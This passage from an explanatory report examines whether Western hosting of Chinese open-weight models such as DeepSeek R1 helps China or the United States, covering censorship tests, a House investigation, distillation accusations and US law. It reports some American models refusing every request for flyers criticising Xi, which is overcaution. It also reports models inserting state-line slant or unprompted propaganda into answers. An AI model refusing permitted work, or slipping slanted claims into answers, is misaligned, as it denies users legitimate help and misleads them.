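The retraining removed the refusals and stock answers. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 of their prompts and found no censored answers. For 600 of the prompts, they also compared its answers with uncensored ones they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. One chose the original R1's answer 62.5% of the time, and the other 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the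 manifesto Charter 08. According to one of the judges, Qin was not a student leader and had only signed the manifesto.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how often R1 1776 was wrong, because a judge had to pick one answer even when both were good or both were bad. AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own technique. It is fair to conclude that R1 1776 answered everything and was somewhat more likely to get the facts wrong. Perhaps the retraining led it to give confident answers about people and events it had little information on.

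Slant may be harder to remove than refusals. Colville and colleagues found that none of the retrained models they tested was entirely free of the Chinese government's line. Some were Chinese models that companies had adapted for other purposes, such as NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on V3. NurAI gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country," but when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's," it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Their method was qualitative and they asked each question three times, so the results show that such lapses happen but not how often. A host that sells a retrained copy should test it with many wordings and in several languages, checking both whether it answers and whether its answers are accurate.

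### Whether customers should care

Many businesses would reply that none of this affects them, because they use R1 for contracts, code or customer service. *R1dacted* offers some support for this view. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate the deleted Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A law firm using R1 to summarize contracts therefore has little reason to expect censorship, even if a contract mentions Taiwan.

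The reply is weaker when the work depends on what the model says about the world. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Albergotti that financial firms worry about how such a model would describe risk in China's property market. CEIAS cites a study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. The slant can also affect answers about subjects outside China. When Estonian testers asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it answered vaguely but added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue," according to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. If CrowdStrike's result on trigger words holds up, even programmers could be affected. A newspaper, school or investment bank has good reason to avoid the original R1 for such questions, but most other businesses can probably tolerate the slant.

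Another reply is that Western models have biases too, which is true, and some of those biases favor Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset. The researchers asked American models the same political questions in English and Chinese. Evaluators rated the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

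Some American models also refuse to criticize Xi. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models for flyers criticizing various heads of state and government. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model like R1, but a customer who switched to it to avoid censorship would still have encountered some. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the board's political requests.

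These findings make it hard to treat American models as a neutral standard, but they don't make American and Chinese models equivalent. R1 censored thousands of questions that three American models had not flagged as unsafe. Neither the Nature study nor the Oversight Board found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies, whereas Chinese law requires DeepSeek's service to follow the official line. An American developer that finds such bias in its model is free to correct it and say so publicly. DeepSeek could not safely do the same in China, so whoever hosts or adapts the weights abroad has to make the correction.

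## Does Western hosting help China or the United States?

An American business that runs R1 through Together pays an American company that uses American chips, and it owes DeepSeek nothing. It also starts to build its products on a Chinese model. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about which country benefits more.

### Three positions

In July 2026, nearly 200 startups urged the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models. Their newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and White House science chief Michael Kratsios. The signatories, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight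 AI*). Hosts can also argue that their customers' data stays out of China and that spending on computing goes to American companies.

The chairmen of the two House committees think the United States is repeating its mistake with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from.

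Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, are more concerned about the rest of the world. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers, so when Together, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models, they supply computing that China lacks. At least 16 hosts based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that such hosting adds to China's soft power, especially in poorer countries, and earns money for Chinese developers.

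These positions conflict less than they seem to. The startups are talking about American companies that use AI, and Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick about those that make it. Cheap Chinese models could easily help the first group and hurt the second.

### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. Their inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and expanded to DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics.

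Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

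Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk to data, but they say it also makes adoption hard to measure, because a company that pays no Chinese developer leaves no record of a purchase. They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive," which is fair because the companies were chosen for using Chinese models and so cannot show how common the practice is.

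The committees also found that the Chinese military wants some of the same models. A July tender for a military cyber training center required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This is a good reason to watch those developers, but it has little to do with hosting, because the Chinese military can run the weights whether or not companies like Airbnb do.

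The report ends with 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to:

- support American open-weight models, with access to federal computing and purchases by federal agencies
- set a standard for tracing where models come from, along with an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains
- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
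- test Chinese models systematically
- scrutinize American companies that sell labeled training data to Chinese labs.

None of the recommendations described by Bot Mutiny or in Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* is aimed specifically at hosts. If they were adopted, Together could still sell DeepSeek's models to most private customers. It would lose business from federal contractors' government work and probably some from power companies and similar customers, and other customers would ask it to document each model's origin.

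### Who gets the money

DeepSeek's license lets companies host R1 without paying. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, a firm that moved from DeepSeek's service to Together in January 2025 would have stopped paying DeepSeek $9.88 and instead paid an American company $84. So the argument that hosting earns money for Chinese developers does not hold for R1, at least not directly.

Western hosting could bring in more money for the developers of some newer models. The House chairmen write that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which lets a developer ask for a share of the revenue. If DeepSeek had asked for 10%, to take a hypothetical figure, it would have received $8.40 from the $84 job without running the model itself. That is nearly as much as it charged for doing the whole job. At Together's later Throughput price, its share would have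 been 99 cents. Whether a host counts as a large commercial user depends on the wording of each license, so a model whose weights are free to download may not be free to host.

Developers can also gain indirectly. A customer who likes a model on Together may later try the developer's own service, and outside engineers publish improvements that the developer can copy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for making money from free models but calls their long-term viability uncertain. According to the House chairmen, leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from the state, which would mean that China is subsidizing American users for now.

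A model's developer gets no data from a US host. *Two Loops*, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models strengthen China because factories and logistics networks use them and generate real-world data, which then improves the models. Requests to Together don't contribute to that process, because DeepSeek never sees them. American companies that sell training data help Chinese labs much more directly. The House committees cite a Forbes report that puts those sales at about $500 million a year, though they don't confirm the figure.

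### How hard it would be to stop

DoorDash's estimates suggest that reliance on Chinese models is less alarming than the comparison with Huawei implies. The company said that replacing one Chinese model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A carrier has to send crews to its towers to replace Huawei equipment, while a Together customer using an unmodified model can often switch by changing the model's name in a line of code. The customer would then have to test whether the new model works as well. Customized models like Airbnb's take longer to replace because the company has to repeat the customization.

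DeepSeek and Beijing also cannot switch off a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded. DeepSeek could change the license for its next model or stop publishing weights, but existing copies of R1 would keep working. An American host's customers are therefore safer from a cutoff than people who use DeepSeek's own service, which DeepSeek could close to foreigners overnight.

They would still depend on China releasing the next model. The House chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs of tighter control. So far, Chinese labs are still releasing their best models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July 2026, a day ahead of schedule. Ten days earlier, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI,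 had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such releases.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, the ones on American servers would become outdated. Together replaced the original R1 less than a year after it began selling the model, which gives a rough idea of how long a model stays competitive. Customers would probably have months to switch, and most would need much less time. Dependence is therefore a problem mainly if American developers have given up on open-weight models in the meantime, leaving customers without a good alternative.

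The chairmen's argument about tracing models is stronger. Anysphere's customers could not have decided to stop using a Moonshot model they didn't know they were using. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Cisco research found country-of-origin labels can hide which earlier models a product was built from.

### Whether American open models are good enough

American developers publish open-weight models too. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. But the best American open model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

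Available figures also suggest that Chinese open models are widely used. They accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, were all Chinese. Neither figure measures the whole market. A company may download a model many times, or download it once and use it for years, and OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices. Airbnb says that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models." Still, all seven models that Together listed at launch for its US-only service were Chinese, and hosts have good reason to offer what customers want.

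An American and a Chinese model of the same size and design cost a host the same to run. The hard part is paying to train a model that anyone may then use for free. Nearly free Chinese models make this harder by cutting into the revenue that American developers need to recover their investments, as The Edge Singapore points out.

A ban might help American developers by removing this competition, but startups would have to pay more until someone replaced the banned models. Public support for American open models would avoid that cost, and it is the only policy here that both the startups and the chairmen would probably like. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

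### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek of training V3 and R1 on the outputs of American models. The accusation made it harder for hosts to describe R1 as something DeepSeek had made and given away.

DeepSeek openly used distillation when it trained Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to Chinese companies using it on American models against the owners' terms of use. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they write that six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers,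 and used a gray market of proxies to get around limits on access from China. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what this data would have cost.

If the agencies are right, part of what Together sold in 2025 came from the work of American labs, which received nothing for it and had to compete against it. This gives the government a reason to act against Chinese developers regardless of where customers' data goes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in July that the administration could sanction companies found to have stolen intellectual property this way.

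However, the agencies' advisory lists 12 American models as sources for V3 and R1, and at least eight came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, for example, and GPT-5 in August. Those models could have contributed to later updates, but not to the R1 that Together began selling in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time.

In 2025 the House Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to make the original R1, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood also pointed out that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model could learn to do this from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

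Distillation also may not fully explain DeepSeek's progress. In other testimony to the committee, Chan emphasized that Chinese companies have too few chips and have had to find engineering solutions, such as designs like R1's that use only some of the weights for each token. Both accounts are probably partly true, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much distillation and engineering each contributed to R1's quality.

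Even if the accusation is entirely correct, it is a better argument for protecting American models than for banning hosts. The agencies' three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other. A ban on hosting would come after the copying was done. It might reduce the reward for copying, but developers of freely licensed models earn little from hosts anyway.

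Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to a November 2026 Reuters story. On the wider dispute, China's embassy in Washington says that politicizing trade and technology will "only stifle global AI advances." *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The American startups make a similar point about costs.

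### What the law allows

No US rule prohibits American companies from hosting Chinese models for private customers. That includes the GLM models, even though their developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts exports to a company but doesn't forbid Americans to use what the company has published. Together can therefore download GLM-5.3 and sell access to it, but it might need a license to send Zhipu unpublished technology.

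Several measures would go further, or already do for some customers:

| Measure | Would it reach a US host? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, January 2025 | Probably, because downloading weights could count as importing them | Not law, and expires with this Congress in January 2027 |
| Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | Yes, for sales to federal civilian agencies | In force |
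| Sanctions for distillation | Possibly, depending on their terms | Threatened |
| Bill to promote American open models | Not as a restriction | Before Congress |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Mostly through federal contractors and critical infrastructure | Proposed |
| Disclosure rule | Mostly through its customers | Under discussion |

The Department of Homeland Security's order is the strictest of these now in force. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove existing ones unless they obtain an exception. Most of the risks it lists concern DeepSeek's own service, such as servers in China and flaws in the iPhone app. But the order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations," according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order doesn't define that phrase, so a cautious agency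 would assume it includes R1 on Together's machines. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

For everyone else, the administration seems to have become more cautious. In July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI. By November, officials were discussing only whether to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

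Together already advertises its Chinese models, so a disclosure rule would matter more to customers like Airbnb, which might switch models to stay off the list. The rule would also have to define a Chinese model, which is hard. The distilled Llama model in Together's first R1 offer combined Meta's work with DeepSeek's, and if the security agencies are right, R1 had itself learned from American models.
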